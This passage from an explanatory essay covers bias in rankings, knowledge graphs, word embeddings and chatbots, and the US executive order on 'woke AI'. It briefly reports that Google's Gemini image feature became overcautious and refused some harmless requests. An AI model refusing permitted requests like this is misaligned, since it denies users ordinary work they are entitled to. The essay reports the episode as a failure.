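Moving one of the women up to rank 2 would bring their share to 20%. The system could also shuffle the list for each reader, so that the shares even out over many searches. Neither change would make the results less useful to readers here, because the ten articles are equally relevant.

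Items in a ranking usually differ a little in relevance, and the ranking can turn that small difference into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a programming job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower, but when an employer sees the applicants in that order, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, but by their formula it is 45% less.

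Their solution is to randomize the order within limits. A program calculates how often each item should appear at each rank, so that the list is as useful as possible while meeting a fairness rule, and then draws a ranking for each user. They tried several rules:

- **Equal attention** gives the average item in each group the same attention. In the job example this made the list only 0.4% less useful. But the rule ignores relevance, so if the women's scores fell to almost zero, the program would still put an unsuitable candidate in about every second place.
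- **Attention in proportion to relevance** avoids that problem, because a group gets more attention only if people find its items more relevant.
- **Clicks in proportion to relevance** looks at what the attention leads to, which for a job applicant is closer to what matters.

The rules that use relevance suit an encyclopedia better, but they depend on a fair estimate of relevance. Singh and Joachims assume that the true values are known. They mention that prejudice among 3% of employers might explain the men's tiny advantage, but set the problem aside. A search engine that estimates relevance from clicks and links would constantly face this problem, since Noble's searches showed how badly such signals can serve a minority.

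The Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a long-running series of contests for search researchers, tried these ideas on English Wikipedia in 2021 and 2022. Teams ranked articles for volunteers who wanted to improve the encyclopedia's coverage of a topic. The rankings had to be relevant and give a fair share of attention to articles about different groups.

The organizers had to decide what a fair share was. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, explain that using Wikipedia's own proportions as the target would reward systems for copying its biases, while equal shares would ignore real differences in how many relevant articles each group has. Nobody knows what the proportions would be if neither Wikipedia nor society were biased. The organizers therefore averaged Wikipedia's actual proportions with an ideal, which was equal shares for gender and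 the distribution of the world's population for location. In the chemists example, the target for women would be 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%.

This compromise is sensible, but nothing in the data supports weighting the two sides equally, and a different weighting would change which systems look fair.

The 2021 results suggest that rankings can be made fairer with little loss of relevance. One system scored 0.66 for fairness and another 0.83, on a scale where 1 is best, while their relevance scores were almost the same (0.212 and 0.207). That contest considered only location and gender. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder version with additional attributes, including occupation, the age of the subject and the location of an article's sources. Together the attributes produced more than 11 million combinations. Fairness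 scores in the main task ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021 because the categories differed, but no team came close to meeting all the fairness requirements at once.

Gaps in the data also affect the scores. Wikidata records a gender for 99.98% of the people with English Wikipedia biographies, but a country of citizenship for only 74% of the people it lists. Ekstrand and colleagues could not easily tell whether citizenship was missing more often for people from certain regions. If it was, a system could look fair to a region because many of its people were not counted as belonging to it.

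A fair ranking changes who gets attention but not the articles themselves, and it cannot include a biography that nobody has written. The TREC task is more promising than most in this respect because its users were editors, who might improve the articles they found. But the contest scored the lists and did not check whether any article improved.

### Bias in a knowledge graph

Rankings determine which articles people find, and knowledge graphs influence what a machine treats as a fact. Kraft and Usbeck reviewed 18 studies to find out where bias enters knowledge graphs.

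Bias begins with the choice of facts. About 70% of the people described in Wikidata, which volunteers built, are men and 20% are women, and most of the rest have no gender listed. Some disagreements about facts are political. When a researcher asked online workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain, their answers differed widely. A knowledge graph could store both claims with their sources, but a program that must give a single answer would still have to pick one.

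A graph's designers also have to choose its categories. They set rules about what kinds of things and links it may contain, such as how many people a person can be married to at once. They may also have to decide whether to file a member of some movement under "terrorist" or "protester". Missing categories do damage too. In one medical case, they led to under-reporting of incidents related to race. This is close to what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, except that here a database lacks a category for the experience.

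Many graphs also include facts that software extracted from text. In tests with simple invented sentences, a widely used program for recognizing names made more mistakes with women's names than with men's. Across several such programs, accuracy was lower on average for non-white names. Another program was better at recognizing sentences about men's marriages than about women's, although the test data contained more married women. Errors like these can leave people out of a graph even when the source text describes them correctly.

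Finally, programs use the graph to predict missing facts. One common method, TransE, assigns a vector to each thing and each type of link, then adjusts the vectors until "Lagos" plus "is in" lands close to "Nigeria". To guess a person's missing occupation, the program adds the vector for "has occupation" to the person's vector and finds the nearest job. When researchers tested Wikidata vectors made this way, the highest-scoring analogy was that woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson. That example may overstate the problem, because other high-scoring analogies were less stereotypical and nobody rated the whole list systematically. But the researchers also found that the vectors were more skewed than the graph itself, a comparison no other study in the review made.

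Counting the people in a graph does not reliably show what a program will predict from it. In one experiment, a relatively high share of the animators in the data were men, but the predictions for that job were still biased towards women. An editor who wanted fair predictions would therefore have to test them directly.

Developers now connect language models to knowledge graphs, hoping to reduce errors and bias. Kraft (2025), in *On Knowledge in AI*, examined this practice using Wikidata and found that it does not free the models of bias, as one would expect if the graph is itself biased.

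Kraft also studied 30 of the most popular tests of question answering and reading comprehension. All but one were in English, and several overrepresented men, Christians and Western subjects. A model that knows a lot about European men and little about African women can get an excellent score on such a test, so its developer will have little reason to look for a problem.

### Repairs to the data

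The most obvious repair is to balance the data, and it has had mixed results. Kraft and Usbeck report that researchers tried three solutions for the program that was better at recognizing men's marriages. They discarded examples until there were as many of women as of men, added artificial examples of women, and altered the word embeddings. Discarding examples was the only method that reduced the bias without worsening the program's performance.

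Balancing worked less well for predictions from knowledge graphs. One team added real women from Wikidata and another graph, DBpedia, to the five most common occupations in its training data. The model then predicted more women, but the gap between the share of women in its data and the share in its predictions grew. The method also fails where there is nobody to add, as with female presidents of the United States. A second team added invented women instead, and the effect varied by occupation. The team had more success removing the individual facts that contributed most to a bias.

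These repairs have very different effects on knowledge. When a team adds real women who were missing from the data, the model learns something true. Adding invented women might teach a model that women can be engineers, but those women should not appear in an encyclopedia. Removing facts makes predictions fairer but leaves the record less complete, which is acceptable only if the full record is kept somewhere else.

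The best way to balance a reference work is slow and done mostly by people. Kraft and Usbeck recommend edit-a-thons, where volunteers, many of them new, add missing material. They also urge researchers to update their datasets often, because a biography written this year cannot improve a model trained on an old copy of Wikidata.

### Taking gender out of the vectors

Other researchers changed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, instead of the data. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published an influential method for doing this. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes its aim as removing problematic relationships, such as the link between women and homemaking, while keeping the harmless ones.

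The method first finds a gender direction, roughly the line that runs from words like "she" to words like "he". It then takes each word that ought to be neutral and subtracts the part of its vector that lies along that line:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · *g*) *g*

Here *g* is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, and the dot denotes the dot product, which measures how far the old vector extends along *g*. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first of which was gender, and "nurse" was (−0.6, 0.8). The repair would change it to (0, 0.8), and a test of the gender direction alone would show no bias.

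Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods of removing gender bias from word embeddings and concluded that they mostly hid it, because the bias remained in the distances between words. For example, "nurse" may lose its gender component but stay close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", partly because people have written about all three jobs in the ways they write about women. A program that learns from those distances can predict which words were associated with women before the methods were applied.

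This repair mainly improved the score, because the method subtracts the quantity that the score measures. A good score was therefore guaranteed and gave no information about the rest of the vector. Gonen and Goldberg's result shows that researchers should check a repair with a measure it was not designed to improve. Current language models are far more complicated than these embeddings, so repairs to them may not all fail in the same way.

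Researchers have since applied the same subtraction to occupations in a knowledge graph. Kraft and Usbeck report that the method removed the link between gender and occupation, again by its own measure, and that the predictions became less accurate as it removed more of the gender information.

A more promising method trains two programs against each other, one to remove signs of gender from a person's vector and the other to predict the gender from what is left. In one study, the gender predictions ended up close to chance, and a separate program could still predict people's occupations as well as before. A related experiment used a different technique and was less successful. It adjusted a model towards giving every religion equal probability, but some of the bias remained, probably because other facts about a person revealed their religion.

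Equal probability for every religion is a reasonable goal for a program that must not take religion into account, but it makes no sense for one that has to state a particular pope's religion. An encyclopedia needs to keep such facts and stop programs from drawing unfair conclusions from them, so how programs use the facts matters as much as the vectors do. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Arvind Narayanan, who helped develop the association test, similarly advised against trying to sanitize language and wanted explicit ways to decide which biases are acceptable in a machine.

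### Agents with different worldviews

People who use a commercial language model usually cannot alter its vectors or its training data, but they can change its instructions. Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, tested how much this can achieve. They wrote 175 open questions with the help of a language model, and two human experts reviewed them. One asks whether museums should return artifacts taken in colonial times. The models answered freely, because Mushtaq and colleagues thought that multiple-choice questions, like those in many surveys of a model's values, restrict what a model can express. (The results of such surveys can also change with the wording.)

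Another model, GPT-4o, then picked out the cultural references in each answer and sorted them under eight labels: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and Others. The score measures how evenly the references are spread. If *p* is the share of references under a label, the score is

*S* = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over the labels) ÷ log 8

The score is 0 if all the references fall under one label and 1 if they are split evenly among the eight labels. A model with 92% of its references under one label and 8% under another would score about 0.13.

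That was the average score of the eight models Mushtaq and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fanar, a model from Qatar. The models referred to Western culture far more than to any other. Fanar gave only slightly more space to Islamic culture than the others did. These models are all old now, so current ones may start from a different score.

Mushtaq and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they told the models to consider many traditions, which raised the average score to 0.26, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 0.56. The other, which scored 0.94, used several GPT-4o agents, each told to represent one culture, and another agent that merged their answers.

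The improvement is real in the sense that a reader who asks about colonial artifacts would see traditions that the ordinary answer left out. The improvement also shows that the model had learned something about those traditions in training but did not mention them unless told to, much as ChatGPT left out Akan concepts that it could define if asked. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a quick repair, because new instructions cost much less than new training.

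The score of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a system that has an agent for each culture and then combines what they write will almost inevitably mention all the cultures about equally often. GPT-4o both wrote the answers and sorted the references, so any misunderstanding it had of a culture could affect both tasks. Some of the original scores may also be low because the label "Others" includes references that have nothing to do with culture, so a model that answered mainly in general terms would have scored badly even if it favoured no culture.

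The score also doesn't depend on whether the references are right. Mushtaq and colleagues deliberately left model answers out of the benchmark to avoid importing the biases of whoever wrote them, so an agent could improve the score by inventing an Indigenous belief. The Islamic agent's instructions are to cite the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as the medieval theologian Al-Ghazali. That may produce a respectable summary of a scholarly tradition, but it is a narrow picture of what nearly two billion Muslims think.

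The target of 12.5% is also a choice. It gives the eight labels equal weight, regardless of their share of the written record or the world's population. The researchers drew up the labels themselves, and the same answers would have scored differently if the list had divided Africa into four traditions and merged Europe with Latin America. An even spread may be helpful for a question about the value of tradition, but it would be useless for a question about the date of a battle, as Dhingra's distinction between factual and representational tasks implies.

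A score for accuracy would also be useful. Mushtaq and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WorldBench, on which models made about 1.5 times as many factual errors about sub-Saharan Africa as about North America. They add that retrieval seems to narrow such gaps but not close them. A lower error rate for African countries would mean that people there were getting more correct answers, which a more even spread of references cannot guarantee.

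When there is no table of correct answers, people who know a tradition could judge what an agent writes about it. San Martín (2025) argues for this kind of control in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, which concerns the databases of technical terms that translators use. Specialists would check a model's drafts as lexicographers do. This is slower than adding another agent, and specialists have biases too, but they can reject a sentence that is plausible but wrong.

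## The view that learning systems expose prejudice and so help correct it

The tests that engineers use to find faults in word vectors also reveal something about the people who wrote the text. The software put women's names near family words because of how writers had used those names and words. Some researchers therefore see a biased system as an instrument for studying prejudice. It has learned people's prejudices and, unlike people, can be tested any number of times, so examining its faults may help people correct their own.

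### Rerunning a decision with one fact changed

No one could tell from the figures alone how much of the gap between women's and men's biographies in Wikipedia's deletion nominations came from prejudice. Asking the editors would not settle it, because they might lie or might not know why a page struck them as unimportant. And no one can rerun an editor's original decision with the same page about a man.

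If a program chose the pages, a tester with a copy of it could change the names and pronouns in each biography, run the program again and count how many decisions changed.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, base a legal argument on this difference. They discuss screening decisions, such as whom to hire or admit to college, where American law forbids discrimination but victims find it hard to prove. They concede that nobody can tell what a program will do by reading its code, but a court doesn't need to read the code if it can run the program on the right cases.

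They also separate two programs that people often treat as one. The *screener* gives each applicant a score, and the *trainer* builds the screener from records of past applicants. People first choose which outcome the screener should predict, which facts it may use and how to train it, including on which past cases. The trainer then produces the screener mechanically, so any gap between groups must come from one of those choices or from real differences between the groups, which may themselves result from injustice elsewhere.

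Building a learning system makes people define what they want. A police chief can claim to want "good officers", but whoever builds the training algorithm has to specify an outcome to predict, and a program that predicts arrests will favour different recruits from one that predicts rapport with the community.

The same analysis would work for the imaginary deletion program. If the trainer predicts which pages past editors deleted, it will learn any prejudice they had. Kleinberg and colleagues think that predicting a human judgment, instead of what was being judged, may be the most important way that bias enters by accident. If the program also counts newspaper mentions, some of the gap may come from newspapers. An investigator could retrain it without that count and see how much of the gap disappears.

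Tests that change one fact about a person, such as their sex, can miss some prejudice. A program that never sees an applicant's sex can still mark down graduates of women's colleges. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, argue that studies of the effect of race alone miss unjustified gaps in decisions that are formally "race-blind". They propose comparing similarly qualified people from different groups. In an encyclopedia, swapping pronouns would not reveal that a program undervalues midwives of either sex. A tester would have to compare midwives with equally important surgeons, and people would first have to agree on what makes them equally important.

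### Why software may be easier to fix than people

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the legal argument, extended it in a newspaper article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), which compares two of his studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, and applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with distinctively Black names. The work took months, and the researchers had to fax the résumés and set up telephone numbers with voicemail.

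The second study examined a program that had affected the care of roughly 100 million Americans. Health systems used it to find the sickest patients and give them extra help. The program measured sickness by spending on health care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who got extra help. Mullainathan describes the investigation as a statistical exercise, much like asking the program about hundreds of thousands of patients, one at a time.

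He found that the two cases differed even more in what happened next. The résumé study showed prejudice on average but did not identify which firms were guilty, and training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. In the case of the health program, both the researchers and the manufacturer built prototypes without the bias.

A program can also reveal prejudice in the people it learned from. Amazon trained a hiring program on the company's past decisions. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out that the program revealed a bias against women that people had missed when they looked at decisions one at a time. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, Mullainathan argues that each discovery of a biased program should make us even more worried about human decisions.

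A program's bias is fair evidence of human prejudice when the program has copied human decisions, as Amazon's hiring program did. It is less reliable evidence in the case of the health program, whose bias came largely from a poor choice of what to measure. A researcher has to rule out the filters, the ratings and the training method as causes before blaming a model's prejudice on the people who wrote its training text.

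### A century of stereotypes in word vectors

Books from 1910 can provide evidence of the attitudes of Americans who can no longer be surveyed. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used word embeddings trained separately on each decade's text, mostly American, from 1910 to 1990. Coauthor James Zou told Stanford News (2018) that embeddings could serve as "a microscope" for studying how stereotypes had changed.

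They averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "female" to get one point for women, and did the same for men. For an occupation or adjective *w*, the measure is in essence

bias(*w*) = distance from *w* to the men's point − distance from *w* to the women's point

A positive number means that the word is closer to the women's point. If "nurse" is 1.2 from the men's point and 1.1 from the women's, its bias is 0.1. Each subtraction uses distances from a single decade, so it does not matter that vectors from different decades lack a common set of directions.

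To check their bias scores, Garg and colleagues compared them with census data. In a modern embedding trained on Google News, women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its bias (*r*² = 0.499). The historical embeddings were much noisier, with an *r*² of only 0.236 for all decades combined. But the average bias across occupations followed women's growing share of the workforce quite closely, so the method is better for broad trends than for single words.

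The embeddings also placed some occupations closer to women than the number of women in them would predict, and people who rated the same occupations online tended to exaggerate in the same direction (a correlation of 0.81). This helps distinguish knowledge from prejudice in a link such as the one between "nurse" and "woman". The part of the link that the census explains could be either, but the part that matches people's exaggerations looks much more like a stereotype.

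The study used surnames to measure ethnic stereotypes and checked the results against surveys in which Princeton students had picked traits for Chinese people in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Changes in the students' answers accounted for 47% of the variation in how the embeddings changed, though this figure is based on at most 15 traits.

These were the five adjectives most strongly associated with women (compared with men) and with Asian surnames (compared with white ones):

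| Decade | Women | Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950 | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
| 1990 | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

The rankings include odd entries such as "morbid", which suggests they are noisy, and Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words. The overall pattern of adjectives for women changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other two consecutive decades. Words for competence, such as "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them equally associated with women and men a little after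 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no clear trend.

This history of American prejudice leaves out Black Americans because the method identifies groups by surname, and Black and white Americans share too many surnames. Published text also gives a partial view of any period. In an earlier version of the paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) caution that what people wrote in 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes.

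Researchers have used similar instruments to compare cultures. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the association test to text in dozens of languages, drawn from 82 editions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web pages. Surprisingly, it found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. But the word lists were translated from an American test, so the study could not have detected stereotypes that have no American equivalent.

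### Models trained on old novels

Word vectors cannot answer questions, so some researchers have turned to language models. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, published between 1950 and 2019. They took three existing models and trained a separate copy of each on the novels of each decade. The copies then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each, and GPT-4 sorted the answers. These are some of the results for Llama 3:

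| Novels from | Chief executive is a woman | Chief executive is a man | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in the last column between the 1990s and the 2000s to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That rise is six answers out of 50, which could easily be chance, and the figure for the 1980s was almost as high as the one for the 2000s. Garg and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because they found that words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism in the *New York Times* after those attacks and after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The growing share of women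 among the chief executives is more convincing, though it too rests on a few answers per decade.

When Madhusudan and colleagues tried word vectors on the 1950s novels, they got no result for "CEO" because the term did not appear there. Their language model still completed the sentence. They count this as an advantage, but the model may have drawn on the modern text it learned from first. They reply that the bias must come mainly from the books, because the three models gave similar answers after training on the same ones. However, models from different companies also learn from much of the same web text, which could make their answers similar too.

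*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tentatively concludes that a model may need to learn from period prose alone to represent a historical outlook reliably. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes a small model of this kind, trained on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, Mary Shelley and George Eliot. Its training data contains no modern web text. But ten novelists are a narrow sample of any society, and most people of their time wrote no novels.

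### Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, also thinks that AI reflects us, but draws a gloomier conclusion. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares systems trained on human records to mirrors. As she explained to Nonprofit Quarterly (2024), a mirror can show only the light that reaches it. She objects, much as Bender and colleagues did, that billions of people hardly appear in the data.

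Kleinberg and colleagues, who are among the optimists, warn of the same problem. A training algorithm can learn only from cases with recorded outcomes, so a firm that never hired women has no data on how well women would have done. Similarly, a system trained on text can reveal how writers described a group, but it is much worse at revealing whom they ignored.

Vallor's other worry is that people will mistake AI's reflection of the past for a forecast. A program trained on past decisions about where to send the police will send them back to the same poor neighbourhoods, unless someone designs it not to. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes her description of AI tools used in this way as "straitjackets on our moral, intellectual, cultural and political imagination". Vallor told New Humanist (2024) that an AI mirror cannot reflect our capacity to do something we have never done.

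The century of word vectors is a partial answer to Vallor. It shows that Americans changed how they wrote about women within a decade or so, which is evidence of the capacity she fears we will forget, though it does not show what people will do next. The change is visible only because the researchers analyzed each decade separately. An ordinary chatbot learns from all periods at once and answers in the present tense, so a reader can't easily tell which parts are out of date. Her argument is therefore much stronger against using AI as an authority than against using it as an instrument.

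She says that people could design AI to detect unfair patterns, for example by flagging job applications that are about to be rejected for the wrong reasons. But she complains that organizations more often use AI to repeat old decisions faster.

### Who can run the test

Some critics doubt that the people who could run these tests will want to. A company has its program and its records, but may not want to create evidence against itself. People the program treats badly have a reason to test it but usually have no access. Fortune (2019) reported on researchers who studied 19 sellers of hiring software using material the companies had made public. The lead investigator, Manish Raghavan, said that sellers claimed their customers were becoming more diverse. He said this might be true, but that recommending more people did not guarantee recommending the right ones.

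Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on access to a program's components. They want the law to require companies to store all of them, including the training data, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also limit the argument to systems that stay fixed long enough to inspect, and exclude Google search, which keeps retraining on new data and may leave no complete record of how it worked at a given moment. An AI answer based on a live web search raises a similar difficulty.

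Public chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because anyone can type in two questions that differ in a single detail. The researchers who asked about airstrikes in Hebrew and Arabic, for example, changed only the language. Morewedge and colleagues note that outsiders can also audit a system with volunteers, bots and public data, though cleaner experiments need the company's help. Developers who publish a model's internal numbers let others rerun exactly the same model years later, but most of them don't release the training data.

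Mullainathan proposes regulation in response. Companies would have to store the data, as financial firms already must, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors would examine it while protecting commercial secrets. In 2019 he wrote that the United States had no such system. Sunstein (2020), another of the four, concedes that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination. The optimists' claim is therefore about what AI could do under better laws.

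Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people who hold this view "bias-fixers" and their opponents "bias-blockers". The bias-blockers would keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. The bias-fixers can reply that a ban leaves those decisions to people, and a person's decision can't be rerun to check it for bias.

### From exposure to correction

For this view to be right, three things have to happen:

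1. The bias becomes visible.
2. Someone accepts it as bias.
3. Someone with the power to change it does so.

The optimists have made a good case that learning systems can reveal bias, at least for groups that appear in the records and that a researcher thinks to test for. In this respect, AI improves on having only people to question.

People readily accepted the finding of bias in the health case because everyone involved wanted to find the sickest patients, and spending was plainly a bad way to do it. Reference works seldom have such a clear goal. A test can show that a chatbot explains fatherhood in terms of Western biology, but some readers will consider this biased and others will consider it correct. People may also take a stereotype in a model's output as confirmation of what they already believed.

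People who see a prejudice may still lack the power to correct it. The maker of the health program could alter it, but nobody can update the newspapers and histories that a language model learned from. Amazon abandoned its hiring program, but this did not change the habits of the recruiters whose decisions had trained it. Mullainathan himself writes that fixing the biases of society is no easier than fixing those of people. Experiments on whether people correct the prejudice they see, and records of what companies did after audits, are direct evidence of how often exposure leads to correction.

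## The view that developers add the bias and neutral machines can remove it

People may disagree about whether an answer is biased because some regard attempts to correct bias as the bias itself. They think the main distortion comes from the people who build and steer AI systems, and from left-leaning editors of the reference works these systems learn from. Without that steering, they argue, a machine would be much closer to neutral. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, is the best-known person to hold this view. In July 2025 the United States government adopted a version of this view for the AI it buys.

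### The charge against Wikipedia

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger wrote in a 2020 blog post that the site's neutral point of view policy was "dead". He complained, for example, that the article on Barack Obama left out well-known scandals while the one on Donald Trump was relentlessly unflattering. In 2025 he proposed nine reforms, including allowing competing articles on the same subject and abolishing the site's blacklists of sources.

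The point about sources matters most for AI. If editors rule out most of one side's newspapers, an article can summarize the remaining sources faithfully and still favor the other side. Editors would reply that they exclude outlets for printing falsehoods, whatever their politics, and a few hand-picked articles aren't enough evidence to show who is right.

Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In June 2025 he announced that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train on the result. He promised that Grokipedia, which xAI launched that October, would be a "massive improvement" on Wikipedia. But Grok learned what counts as an error from xAI and from the same corpus it would be correcting.

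### How developers can move a model's politics

People who blame developers for the bias point to post-training and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Both can change a model's politics. Mind Matters (2024) quotes the researcher David Rozado, who found it "relatively straightforward" to move a model to a chosen political position with modest computing power and little training data. His finding shows that a developer could do this, but it is not evidence that any company has.

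xAI itself provided a real case. In July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported, new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. When Brookings, a think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Grok was the only one that had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

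A biased chatbot can also influence its users. University of Washington researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean in its direction than those who used the ordinary one.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google's Gemini is the standard example of a correction that went wrong. In February 2024, users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got Black and Asian people in uniform. Gemini also changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Within days, Google stopped it from making pictures of people.

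Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

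Google was trying to fix a real problem. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, notes that image generators tend to sexualize women and lighten their skin, because so many of the photographs they learn from are sexualized pictures of light-skinned women. Google's mistake was to apply one rule both to requests that do not specify who to show and to requests about history, which Dhingra treats as separate kinds of question.

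Critics saw the errors as proof that Google put its politics ahead of the truth. Google's explanation is more consistent with carelessness, since a company with a progressive agenda has no reason to want images of Black Nazis. But Google still released the feature with these errors, which suggests that its testers were mostly looking for too little diversity, not too much.

### The US order on "woke AI"

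President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 23 July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order, The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites the Gemini images and tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

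- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order's description of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which nearly everyone would call a bias, but it also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People disagree about those concepts, so a model that avoided them would not be neutral. Brookings notes that President Biden warned in his order on AI that irresponsible use of it reproduces inequality, while Trump treats the effort to prevent this as the danger.

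The order's binding part is milder than its preamble. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can therefore comply by disclosing its system prompt or test results. The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models.

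Officials then had to turn these principles into contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) sent agencies a guidance memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) objected that vendors could evaluate themselves and that existing contracts would get little scrutiny.

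The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened the language of its AI contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies had major objections to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final version, released at the end of September, mostly dropped that phrase and removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. The government may still test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases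 Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

The Pentagon kept the original wording. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and offered contract templates they can adapt, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The order therefore still stands in late 2026, but the promises a company must make depend partly on which agency is buying.

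### Left and right in short answers

Claims of a left-wing slant go back to ChatGPT's first months. In early 2023, German researchers judged it "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". In April, Brookings confirmed that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about Trump, and in May found that it would write poems about both.

In a later study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, one of the researchers adds that people rated Grok the most left-wing. An accurate answer can favour one party, so a perceived slant is not necessarily an error. But it is hard to dismiss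 the slant as a Republican grievance, because Democrats saw it too.

The Washington Post used questions from this study to test newer models in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post asked every question five times, and the results stayed fairly stable.

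OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok was probably trained on the same data as its rivals, or even on their answers. If so, a developer who wants a conservative model may still get a left-leaning one.

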